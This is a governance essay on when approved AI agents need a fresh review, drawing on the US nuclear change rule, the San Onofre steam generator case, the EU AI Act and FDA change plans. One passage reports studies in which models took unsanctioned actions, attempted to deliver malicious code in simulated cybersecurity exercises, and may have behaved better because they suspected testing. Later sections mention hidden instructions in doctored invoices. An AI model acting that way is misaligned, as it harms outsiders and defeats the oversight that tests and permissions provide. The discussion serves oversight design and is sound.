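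Unlike a single review, a review in steps lets reviewers see how the model behaved in the previous step. When OpenAI screened GPT-3 applications, its reviewers had a short description and a video that the developer had chosen to make. It is much harder for applicants to skew a record of several weeks of real use in their favour.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to a model trained for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure. It paused access and used the failures to build new tests. A screening form could not have listed these failures in advance, because nobody had seen them yet.

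An agent can also do harm when only staff use it. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so a review before staff use or release would have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI seems to recognise this problem. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. That would put a check much earlier, although OpenAI says it is still working towards fully rigorous safety arguments.

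### When the model changes and the form does not

With capability drift, the requester has nothing to correct on the form. If the brokerage's supplier replaced the model used by the analyst's status-report agent, every answer on her form would still be true, but the agent could do things that nobody considered when her manager approved it.

METR has a measure that gives a sense of the speed. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR estimated, mainly from software tasks, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year, that means growth of

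2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

If an organisation always moves its agent to the latest model, an agent approved with a model that could manage three-hour tasks would have one that could manage 30-hour tasks by the next annual review. Keeping the same version avoids this kind of drift.

Time horizons grow less between reviews if the reviews are more frequent, but they still grow. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. Time horizons would roughly triple in six months. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

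Risk does not rise in step with task length, because permissions still limit the harm an agent can do. A model that can handle a 30-hour job adds risk through longer work only if someone assigns it such a job. The trend toward longer tasks may also be slower outside software. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are hard to check.

Giving an agent a longer job can increase the risk simply because the agent has more time to go wrong. OpenAI says its own long-running model had more opportunities to take unwanted actions because it was persistent. With an invented rate of one serious unwanted action per 1,000 hours of work, a three-hour job has about a 0.3% chance of including one, and a 30-hour job about 3%. A new model's hourly rate may be much higher or lower.

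In AISI's original tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, while the other six models together did so in 1 of 79. This suggests that how often agents take such actions can depend heavily on the model. To see whether the behaviour was more widespread, Järviniemi and colleagues then placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

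| OpenAI model | Rate | Anthropic model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Opus 5 | 1% |
| | | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| | | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The rate rose with each OpenAI model. Among the Anthropic models, it rose sharply and then fell almost to zero in those released after Mythos 5. This suggests that capability alone does not determine the risk, since the later Anthropic models would otherwise have been at least as dangerous as Mythos 5.

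The fall may be less reassuring than it looks. The later Anthropic models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, but the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was that it faced practical obstacles, not that the attack would be wrong. A reviewer who approved an agent because of this result would have been relying partly on the model's lack of skill. If a more capable model replaced it, that protection could disappear even though the answers on the form stayed the same.

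## The US nuclear rule on changes after approval

Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, the operator of a US nuclear plant can make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as long as they don't undermine the safety analysis behind the plant's licence. The operator decides whether a change needs permission. The rule is an unusually precise trigger, meaning something that sends an approved design back for review. A faulty steam generator design at the San Onofre plant in California still got through, although people disagree about whether a fuller review would have caught the fault.

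### From a proposed change to a licence amendment

Every plant has a final safety analysis report ("the safety report" below). It describes the equipment and procedures, the accidents the plant must withstand, and the calculations showing that the plant would withstand them. *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the text of the rule on eCFR, defines a "change" as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the way staff perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work.

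The first stage is a short screen based on this definition. As an invented example, suppose an emergency cooling pump reaches full flow in 8 seconds and the accident calculations assume 10. If the plant replaces it with an identical pump from the same vendor, that counts as maintenance and the rule doesn't apply. If the plant buys an equivalent pump of another make, the change will probably pass the screen, since NRC staff accept that a modification with no adverse effect doesn't need the second stage. But if the new pump takes 12 seconds, it is slower than the calculations assume, and the engineers have to go on to the second stage.

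There they evaluate the change against eight criteria. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change would:

1. make an accident covered in the safety report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of safety equipment covered in the report more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
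5. create the possibility of a new type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new kind of result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material; or
8. depart from a method of calculation that the report used to establish or demonstrate the plant's safety.

For the 12-second pump, engineers would recalculate how hot the fuel gets before the water arrives. If the consequences of an accident hardly change and every limit is still met, the operator can install the pump without asking the regulator. If the fuel's metal casing would exceed its temperature limit, the operator needs a license amendment.

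If a change meets even one criterion, the operator has to apply to the NRC for a licence amendment. The NRC publishes a notice of the application and lets the public request a hearing. Its staff study the proposal and explain in writing why they approve or refuse it. The operator can't make the change in the meantime, but it can redesign it to avoid the criterion, or drop the change. The operator also needs an amendment for any change to its technical specifications, which are the operating limits written into the licence.

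Without the eighth criterion, an operator could install worse equipment, switch from a cautious calculation method to an optimistic one, and report no increase in risk. An operator may still adjust part of a method if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious, or adopt a different method that the NRC has approved for that purpose.

### A written baseline and written reasons

Before 1999, the rule was vaguer, and an operator had to decide whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question" (Federal Register, 1999). Operators applied the old criteria inconsistently, according to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a set of rule changes the NRC proposed in 2026. The industry also complained that the old rule required amendments for trivial changes, and that operators had dropped some beneficial changes to avoid applying for amendments.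 Developers of ChatGPT apps later put off small fixes for much the same reason.

The eight criteria are more specific because they compare the changed plant with a written baseline. They concern the effects of a change, whatever its size. An operator may need permission to change a calculation on paper but not to replace a huge component. This is sensible because a small change can do a lot of harm, but it also means that a very large and complicated project isn't automatically reviewed.

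The operator must also write down its reasons when it decides that a change doesn't need an amendment, which gives inspectors a record to check. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends and of changed procedures for five years, and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. US agencies, by contrast, could downgrade an AI use to "not high-impact" and leave the explanation in the public inventory blank.

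One weakness is that the baseline moves. Under the rule, the safety report includes changes the operator has made since the last update, so each "minimal" increase starts from a level that already contains the earlier ones. If ten changes each made an accident 5% more frequent (another invented figure), together they would make it 63% more frequent:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

None of the ten might need an amendment by itself. The NRC could spot the pattern in the operator's reports, provided somebody read them.

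### The San Onofre steam generators

In a plant like San Onofre, hot radioactive water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes inside a steam generator and boils the clean water around them. The tubes keep radioactivity out of the steam, so a worn tube is a safety problem.

Southern California Edison, which ran the plant, replaced the steam generators in Unit 2 in January 2010 and those in Unit 3 a year later. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built the new generators. According to Utility Dive, their alloy resisted corrosion better than the old one but transferred about 10% less heat, so the new generators were larger and had more tubes.

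This was not a like-for-like replacement, which would have fallen outside the rule, although some press reports called it one. Edison carried out both the screen and the evaluation. It concluded that it needed amendments only for changes to the technical specifications, which covered how to inspect and repair the tubes, and for a change to the peak pressure in the containment building after an accident. It judged that the rest of the project, including the new design, met none of the eight criteria. The NRC staff's own account, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), reports that NRC inspectors reviewed the evaluation for Unit 2 before the replacement and raised no issues.

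On 31 January 2012 a steam generator in Unit 3 began to leak, and Edison shut the reactor down. The estimated dose to a member of the public was about one two-millionth of the annual limit. But after only a year of use, more than 100 tubes had worn significantly by rubbing against one another. Unit 2, already shut for scheduled testing, had two tubes with similar wear. Because of a design error, the flow of water and steam inside the generators was harsher than the designers had calculated, and it made the tubes vibrate.

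Edison proposed to run Unit 2 at no more than 70% power for up to 150 days and then inspect the tubes again. The NRC was still reviewing the plan when Edison announced in June 2013 that it would close both units permanently. Utility Dive reported that the closure would cost the plant's owners more than $1.4 billion under a settlement.

The NRC found that Edison had broken its design control rules by failing to verify the design. It rated the violation as having low to moderate safety significance at Unit 3 but very low significance at Unit 2, where no tube had leaked. The failure was the same at both units, so the ratings reflect the damage more than the quality of Edison's work.

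### What the inspector general found

Members of Congress and public interest groups questioned why Edison hadn't needed permission for such a large replacement. The NRC's internal watchdog investigated and delivered its findings, NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process To Replace* (2014), that October. As Dapas and colleagues summarise them, there were three problems with the NRC's oversight:

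- its inspectors missed opportunities in 2009 to find weaknesses in Edison's screening and evaluation;
- the team it sent after the leak didn't record whether Edison should have obtained an amendment; and
- its staff didn't consistently review Edison's updates to the safety report.

According to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*, Edison had submitted six updates over ten years, but NRC staff had documented reviews of only two. Earlier inspections had also found many changes made to the steam generators over 25 years that the safety report didn't reflect.

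At least 14 calculation methods in one section of the safety report had changed, and Edison's screening mentioned none of them. Edison also treated its switch from one engineering program, ANSYS, to another, ABAQUS, as an adjustment to an existing method. It should have treated ABAQUS as a new method and said whether the NRC had approved it for that use. The NRC called this a minor violation because it saw no reasonable likelihood that the switch would have needed approval.

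The safety report also contained little detail about the design of the generators' components, because manufacturers generally treat such information as proprietary. This makes it harder to tell whether a new design departs from the approved one. A company that buys an AI agent has a similar problem if the supplier discloses little about the underlying model.

### Would an amendment review have found the fault?

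A former deputy administrator of the NRC's regional office told the inspector general that Edison should have requested an amendment. World Nuclear News reported the official as saying that the NRC would not have approved the flawed design, while Utility Dive reported only that a review might have discovered the flaw. The weaker claim is easier to believe, because the fault was already known when the official spoke.

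NRC staff disagreed that the change rule was to blame. In their view, it only determines whether the operator needs permission, and separate rules require the operator to check the design first. The designers hadn't recognised the fault, so Edison didn't consider it in its evaluation. The staff concluded that the rule was still adequate, even for major replacements.

They are right that a more careful evaluation probably wouldn't have helped. If Edison's engineers had known how fast the tubes would wear, they would presumably have answered Yes to the second criterion. But the engineers sincerely believed the tubes would wear more slowly, much as the people running Anthropic's cybersecurity tests believed the machines were offline.

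But the former official was talking about what NRC experts might have found by examining the design themselves. To find the fault, they would have had to question the flow calculations. The 2009 inspection is weak evidence that they would have missed it, because those inspectors were checking a sample of Edison's paperwork, not reviewing the design from scratch. Afterwards, the staff decided to update inspection procedures to flag major modifications that technical experts might need to review before operation. An amendment review would probably have improved the odds of finding the fault, though nobody can say by how much.

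Some members of the public suspected that Edison had deliberately designed the generators to avoid an amendment. NRC staff answered that this would have been acceptable, because a change that meets none of the criteria keeps the public adequately protected. Their answer is reasonable if the operator makes the design safer, but it doesn't apply to a requester who changes a Yes to a No and builds the same agent. It is also less reassuring at San Onofre, because nobody had properly verified the design on which Edison based its conclusion.

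### How often screenings are wrong

The NRC doesn't appear to publish an error rate for these screenings, but its inspectors do look at them. NRC staff cite a procedure under which inspectors should consider reviewing 6 to 12 evaluations and 12 to 25 screenings. Reviewing the screenings matters because a change that an operator wrongly clears at the first stage never gets an evaluation.

Samples of this size can't show that errors are rare at one plant. Even if an inspector chose 25 screenings at random and found no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, or 22% with 12 screenings. In practice, inspectors select cases by judgement, and they can overlook errors in the cases they select, as they did in 2009.

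The NRC could estimate the error rate much better by pooling results across inspections. If inspectors reviewed 20 randomly chosen screenings at each of 50 inspections and found 30 errors in total, the estimate would be 3%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 4%. The NRC would have to record how many screenings inspectors reviewed as well as how many were wrong. It should also count separately the errors that would have changed the decision, since many of the others would be paperwork faults like the one over ABAQUS.

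### The changes proposed in 2026

In July 2026 the NRC proposed relaxing the rule in two ways, as part of a revision just over 550 pages long. The public had until 31 August to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

The first proposal would let an operator use a numerical model of the plant's risk to show that an increase under criterion 1 or 2 is minimal. The model would estimate how often the reactor core might be damaged and how often a large, early release of radioactive material might follow. The NRC must already have accepted the model in an earlier application, and the change must preserve safety margins and layers of backup protection. Numerical estimates should make decisions more consistent and would make it easier to add up a series of small increases. They wouldn't help with a fault like San Onofre's, because a model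 that assumes sound tubes will calculate a low risk of tube failure.

Under the second proposal, an operator could change some calculation methods without permission if the NRC had approved its programme for testing those methods and estimating their uncertainty. The NRC argues that operators now put off adopting better tools because doing so would require an amendment. At San Onofre, better testing of the flow calculations might have exposed the error, but letting operators change methods without permission also gives outsiders one less chance to examine their work.

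### Where the comparison with AI agents weakens

Few AI agents have anything like a plant's safety report. The brokerage approved its analyst's agent on the basis of 13 short answers, and nobody had estimated how likely any failure was. The firm would therefore struggle to say whether a new model made some failure "more than minimally" more likely.

Plants also change slowly, and the operator generally knows about a change in advance. Edison's evaluation was ready for inspection in 2009, before the first new generators went in. The supplier of an AI agent may replace its model far more often, perhaps without consulting the customer. The two-year reporting interval would be much too long for agents, because models' time horizons would grow about a hundredfold between reports at the pace METR estimated.

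The effect of a change to an agent is also harder to predict from a description of the change. Nobody could have predicted from the version numbers that Mythos 5.1 would behave so much better than Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. But an organisation can run the old and new models on the same tasks before it switches, whereas Edison couldn't run its new steam generators at full power until it had installed them in the plant.

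## Designing triggers for a new review of an AI agent

An organisation that has approved an AI agent needs rules for when to re-triage it, which means screening it again and reassessing its risk tier. A trigger is the event, measurement or date that starts a re-triage. Triggers that the permission system enforces are the most dependable, because the agent can't gain a new permission without approval. People still have to report changes that software can't detect, such as a new purpose.

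Regulators already use some parts of such a scheme, and cloud companies recommend others, but nobody seems to have published a test of a complete scheme for AI agents. The invoice agent below and its numbers are invented, and the way the parts fit together is a proposal.

### What the approval has to record

Suppose a company approves an agent for its accounts department. The agent opens invoices that suppliers email and copies the details into a spreadsheet, and a clerk checks each entry. Nobody can detect a later change unless the approval describes the agent as it was when it was approved.

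| Field | What the approval says | A later change that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Copy invoice details; never approve or pay | The agent decides which invoices to pay |
| Users | Six accounts clerks | The sales team starts using it |
| Data | One mailbox folder of invoices | It can read suppliers' bank details |
| Tools | Mailbox reader and spreadsheet | It gets a payment tool |
| Permissions | Read the folder, write to one spreadsheet | It can send email |
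| Model | The supplier's exact version number | Any other version |
| Independence | A clerk checks every entry | A clerk checks one entry in ten |
| Expiry | Six months after approval | Anyone uses it after that date |

The brokerage's Standard *Intake questions* cover much of this, including the data sources, the outside services, whether the agent will call other agents, how many people will use it in the first 90 days, and how often it will run each month. They don't cover the model version or an expiry date, so a reviewer couldn't tell from the answers alone that a supplier had replaced the model.

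Requesters have a reason to describe an agent's purpose vaguely. "Help the finance team with invoices" covers paying invoices, so a later request for payment authority would not conflict with it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, notes that providers of high-risk systems face a similar choice, since a broad first assessment leaves fewer later changes to reassess. Recording what the agent must *not* do makes a vague purpose less useful to the requester. It also helps with general office assistants, which usually have no assessed purpose to compare a new use with. If the record says "not for ranking job applicants", that use would conflict with it even when the stated purpose is only "general assistance".

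### Events, measurements and dates

| | Events | Measurements | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | New tool, wider audience, new model | Actions outside the declared set, unusual volume | Expiry after six months, end of a pilot |
| Mainly catch | Scope creep, and capability drift from a new model | Misdescription, and scope creep within existing permissions | Changes that the other triggers missed |
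| Detected by | Permission system, release software or requester | Monitoring software that reads the logs | The register of agents |
| How they fail | Nobody reports the change, or a supplier makes it silently | The threshold is too loose, or a harmful action looks normal | Someone renews the approval without looking |

Events are useful triggers because the company can often act before any harm occurs, by withholding a new tool until someone has reviewed it. They work less well for changes made elsewhere, such as when a supplier replaces the model. According to CERRE, providers commonly test updates on randomly selected users, so two clerks could briefly use different versions. Fixing the version number prevents this, but only until the supplier withdraws that version.

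Events that don't change the agent itself are also easy to forget. CERRE's list of changes that can alter a system's risk includes looser filters, new arrangements for human oversight, and a change in who is responsible for monitoring.

Measurements can catch new behaviour within existing permissions. The invoice agent is allowed to read invoices, so if the clerks began asking it which suppliers looked dishonest, the permission system wouldn't flag the change, but a log of their requests would show it.

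A measurement needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose the company approved the agent for 400 invoices a month and set an alarm for any month with more than double the previous month's volume. If volume grows by 50% a month, the alarm never sounds, but after six months the agent handles more than 11 times the approved volume:

400 × 1.5⁶ ≈ 4,556

An alarm at 800 invoices, twice the approved figure, would sound in the second month.

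Measurements can also detect capability drift. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to measure how much a modified model's behaviour has changed, to help decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one under the EU AI Act. One compares the capabilities or individual answers of the old and new versions, and the other uses indirect measures of how the developer altered the model. A company that buys its models rarely knows how the supplier altered them, so it would have to compare answers, for example by giving both versions the same 200 invoices.

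Scheduled reviews catch changes that nobody noticed, such as the departure of the employee responsible for the agent. The approval should lapse automatically unless someone renews it, because a reminder that nobody acts on adds to a backlog like the one at the US export bureau. A manager with 40 agents to renew in an afternoon is still likely to renew them carelessly, so the renewal form could show each agent's current users and tools, taken from the live system, next to the approved ones. Six months is a guess at the right interval, but a year seems too long for an agent whose model changes, given how fast capabilities are growing.

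### Relying on requesters or on permissions

A requester can report any change she knows about, including a new purpose, which software can't reliably recognise. But she has to realise that the change matters, remember the rule and accept the delay. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on interviews the cloud company AWS held with 154 executives at 128 organisations about their use of AI. Some organisations still applied reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. Some teams stopped asking for approval when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for it. The interviews don't show how common this is, and AWS sells AI services, but one would expect people to skip a review that takes longer than the work.

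A permission system can trigger a review without the requester's cooperation. If the invoice agent doesn't have permission to send email, someone has to request it before the agent can write to suppliers, and that request can open a review automatically. AWS also recommends setting security limits outside the agent, because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules". The UK AI Security Institute's replays support this advice, since a written prohibition reduced Mythos 5's attacks but didn't eliminate them.

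Permissions make good triggers only if they are narrow. Suppose the company gave the agent one permission to "use the mailbox", covering both reading and sending. Someone could then add a line to the prompt telling the agent to answer suppliers, and no permission request would reach the reviewers. A permission system also can't detect a clerk who pastes invoices into a chatbot on her own phone.

The company should therefore let software detect new tools, data, users, permissions and models, and rely on requesters mainly to report new purposes and reduced human checking. It can check some of what they report against the logs. If the log shows 300 entries approved within two seconds of one another, the clerks probably aren't checking every entry, even if they say they are.

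### The EU's "substantial modification"

Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system is an event that triggers a new review. *Article 3* defines this as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the Act's high-risk requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

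According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same organisation keeps using it. In seven of the eight areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The trigger therefore often leads to another self-assessment, though the provider has to document it.

Large changes are fairly easy to classify. CERRE imagines a retailer with a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department starts using it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification. It finds the answer less clear if the retailer or its supplier makes only one of these changes:

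- using the system for all the retailer's vacancies;
- retraining it on the latest 12 months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance across demographic groups;
- changing the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the supplier provided; or
- replacing the underlying model with a newer one that has significantly different accuracy.

A rule that looked only at code and training data would miss the new cut-off, although it directly changes who gets an interview.

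The Act's wording doesn't settle such cases. Its definition covers only changes that affect compliance, but the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. On that reading, many routine updates could require a new assessment. CERRE argues for a narrower reading and for published examples of changes that would and wouldn't require one, like those EU guidance already gives for medical software. Apple and Microsoft, which are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to its series on the Act, would benefit from a narrow reading. Still, CERRE is right that a very broad one would discourage providers from improving their systems.

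Planning a change in advance can keep it outside the definition. Article 43 expressly exempts planned changes to systems that continue to learn after launch, if the provider specified and documented them in the first assessment. The definition itself excludes foreseen changes to any system, so a provider might also be able to exclude a new model by planning for it. It is unclear how detailed the plan must be. "We may update the model" shouldn't be enough, because an assessor couldn't evaluate the change from that description.

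CERRE also proposes checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. The substantial modification trigger is untested for AI under the Act because the rules for listed high-risk uses don't apply until December 2027, although the EU has long used a similar idea for other products.

A customer that makes a substantial modification to a system takes over the provider's obligations, as does one that gives the system a high-risk purpose. In their 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council specified that the original provider's help must include information about known limitations and ways the system fails. According to CERRE, the customer doesn't appear to have a direct duty to tell the original provider about the modification. The original provider may therefore never learn that its product now has a different use.

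### Changes the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs the FDA's permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, it can get permission for specified future changes when the FDA first reviews the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). An earlier version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains the three parts of a plan:

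- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the maker intends to make, and how the changed device should perform.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will develop, test and release each change, including the results it must achieve.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will reduce the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspicious moles in photographs, and plans to retrain it for a new camera. Its protocol calls for a test on 2,000 photographs from clinics that supplied none of the training data. The company can release the retrained software without another application as long as it finds at least 95% of the cancers and raises no more false alarms than before. Selling the software to patients for use at home would fall outside the plan, so the company would probably have to apply again.

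Small changes can still add up, so the maker must consider their combined effect as well as each change separately, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Many makers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the law requires them to compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised before those changes. This prevents some of the gradual drift possible under the nuclear rule, where each change becomes part of the safety report.

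An FDA plan also makes it harder to relax the rules for a particular change, because the maker commits to a pass mark before it knows whether the new version will pass. Under the EU's definition, a provider may decide whether a change is substantial when the new version is already finished and customers are waiting for it.

The company with the invoice agent could write a similar plan that lets the supplier's next model replace the current one if it reads at least 99% of 500 test invoices correctly and ignores the hidden instructions in all 50 doctored ones. The FDA has reviewed such plans for real devices, but its guidance doesn't report how the devices performed after they changed. For AI agents, such plans are still a proposal, and they would be harder to carry out because an agent can take many kinds of action, while the mole software gives one kind of answer.

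Even a good plan may test only the product it covers. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to set the sensitivity of alarms on the ward. The maker of the first system updates it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed them. A company should record which of its agents use one another's output, so that a change to one can trigger tests of the others.

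### Sorting ordinary changes into tiers

Most changes to an agent are minor, and reviewing every one would waste time. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends three tiers, numbered in the reverse order of the brokerage's.

| Tier | Examples | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (low risk) | Minor prompt wording, logging settings | Automated tests only |
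| 2 (medium) | New tool, restructured prompt, adjusted model settings | Automated tests and a colleague's review |
| 3 (high) | More autonomy, new category of tool, new model, changed guardrails | Automated tests and several approvers, including the technical lead and business owner |

The automated tests come first, so people spend no time on changes that fail. AWS also recommends having a way to reverse every type of change and rehearsing it each quarter. Reversing a change restores the old version of the agent, but it can't recall an email or payment the agent has already sent.

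AWS reserves the lowest tier for edits that can't materially alter the agent's behaviour. With a language model this is hard to know beforehand, since a small change of wording can have surprising effects. It would be safer to test each edit and move it up a tier if the agent behaves differently. The company also has to decide what counts as a new *category* of tool. It could sort tools by the most harmful thing they can do, such as reading, changing records, contacting outsiders or spending money.

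AWS suggests that when an approver doesn't respond, low-risk changes could go through automatically and riskier ones could pass to a backup approver. Tier 1 has no human approver, so the suggestion for low-risk changes doesn't apply there. If a company applied automatic approval to Tier 2 instead, a new tool could go live without human approval because the approver was away.

A company can partly automate the decision about whether an agent needs a new review. According to Markovic, the Brazilian bank Bradesco classifies AI projects by asking whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a human must stay involved. Each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls. A company could rerun questions like these every time an agent changes and call in a reviewer only if the risk level or the controls would be different.

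AWS doesn't say how well its tiers work in practice, but it warns that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies. This is believable because ChatGPT app developers put off small fixes to avoid long reviews.

### The invoice agent, one change at a time

Over the five months after approval, the accounts department asks for five changes.

| Requested change | Does a trigger fire? | What happens during the review |
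|---|---|---|
| New prompt, with clearer instructions about foreign dates | No, if the tests show no other change in behaviour | No review needed |
| New model | Yes, the version differs from the approved one | The old model keeps running |
| Email access, to ask suppliers about missing order numbers | Yes, a new tool and permission | The agent keeps copying invoices, and clerks write the emails |
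| Authority to pay invoices of up to $500 without a clerk | Yes, a new purpose, tool and permission, and more independence | The agent keeps its existing tasks, and clerks make the payments |
| Access for suppliers, who can ask about their invoices | Yes, a wider audience | Clerks keep using the agent, and suppliers wait |

The new model needs no further review if it passes the tests in an approved change plan. Adding email access, payment authority or external users would require Full review under the brokerage's rules.

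Work rarely has to stop for a new review, because the approved version can usually keep running while the change waits. This gives people less reason to avoid reviews and puts less pressure on reviewers to hurry. But the company should suspend the agent if monitoring shows it doing something outside its approval, because then the running version is in doubt. The agent may also have to stop if the supplier withdraws the old model before the new one has passed review. The company should apply urgent security fixes immediately and review them afterwards.

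The request to add a payment tool omits a fact recorded in the original approval, that the agent reads text written by strangers. This was almost harmless while a clerk checked every entry. Once the agent can pay, a fraudster could email an invoice for $490, perhaps with hidden instructions, and receive the money before anyone looked. A reviewer who compares the proposed agent only with the previous version could easily miss this and approve the request, because the only change is one tool, with a $500 limit, and the agent has read invoices accurately for three months.

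By the fifth month, only the expiry date in the original approval is still correct, and the other seven fields no longer match the agent. A reviewer who sees all the differences together can judge them as a whole, and might allow payments only to existing suppliers, through the bank accounts already on file, with a daily limit enforced by the payment system.

According to Markovic, AWS advises giving an agent more autonomy in steps, like "probation for a new hire". The invoice agent could spend two months preparing payments for a clerk to approve. This would reveal common mistakes but might not show how the agent handles rare fraud. If one invoice in 2,000 is fraudulent and the agent handles 400 a month, it has a 67% chance of receiving no fraudulent invoices in two months. The company would learn more by including some fake invoices in the trial.

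Comparison with the original approval also catches gradual changes in amounts. Suppose the company lets the department raise the payment limit by up to 25% without a review. Five such increases would roughly triple it:

$500 × 1.25⁵ ≈ $1,526

If the company compares each new limit with the previous one, no single increase is large enough to trigger a new review. If it compares each new limit with the one that reviewers approved, the second increase triggers a review, because $781 is 56% higher than the approved limit.

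The baseline has to move eventually, or an agent that has legitimately grown would trigger a review at every small change. It should move only when reviewers have reassessed the whole agent, not when a change falls below the threshold or passes a review of that change alone.

### How many reviews this creates

Suppose the company has 300 agents, each of which changes twice a month, and that 15% of the changes fire a trigger:

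300 × 2 = 600 changes a month

600 × 0.15 = 90 reviews a month

Ninety reviews a month is just over four per working day, assuming 21 working days in a month. If each review takes three hours of reviewers' time, they will need 270 hours a month, or nearly two full-time jobs. About 17 reviews will be open at any moment if each takes four working days from start to finish, and about 64 if each takes 15.

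Reviews won't be spread evenly over time. If a supplier withdraws a model that 120 agents use, 120 triggers will fire at about the same time. Tests approved in advance would save the most work in such cases, because software could run them on every agent and send only the failures to a reviewer.

A company that still has too many reviews may want to raise the threshold. Suppose 12 of the 600 monthly changes are dangerous, and a stricter rule triggers a review for 5% of changes instead of 15%.

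| | 15% of changes fire | 5% of changes fire |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews a month | 90 | 30 |
| Dangerous changes caught | 10 | 7 |
| Dangerous changes missed | 2 | 5 |
| Reviews that find a dangerous change | 11% | 23% |

The company saves 60 reviews a month but misses three additional dangerous changes, or 36 a year. The new threshold would look like an improvement because managers can see that the share of reviews finding something dangerous has doubled, but they can't see the misses. The trade may be acceptable for agents that can only read documents, where a miss probably does little harm, but it is much harder to justify for agents that can make payments.

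### Testing the triggers

Before raising the threshold, the company can mark which of its recent reviews the new rule would have skipped. With these numbers, three months of records would contain 180 such reviews, and reviewers would have found a dangerous change in nine of them. This check takes almost no extra work, because the reviews are already done.

Once the new threshold is in force, nobody reviews those changes, so the company needs random audits. If an auditor picks 20 of the 570 changes that don't trigger a review each month, she will find a dangerous one about once every six months. If she picks the 20 from the 60 changes that only the old rule would have caught, she will find about one a month. She should still check a few of the other 510, because otherwise the company won't learn what both rules miss.

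Audits of recorded changes can't find unrecorded ones, so the auditor also has to choose agents at random and compare their current users, tools, permissions and models with what the company approved. If 30 of the 300 agents have an unrecorded change, a random sample of ten has about a 66% chance of including at least one.

The company can also test its triggers by planting harmless changes. Someone could give ten agents a read-only tool they don't need, without telling the people who run the monitoring, and see how many agents come back for review and how soon. Even if all ten come back, the true detection rate for changes of that kind could plausibly be as low as 74%. If 30 out of 30 come back, the rate is probably at least 90%.
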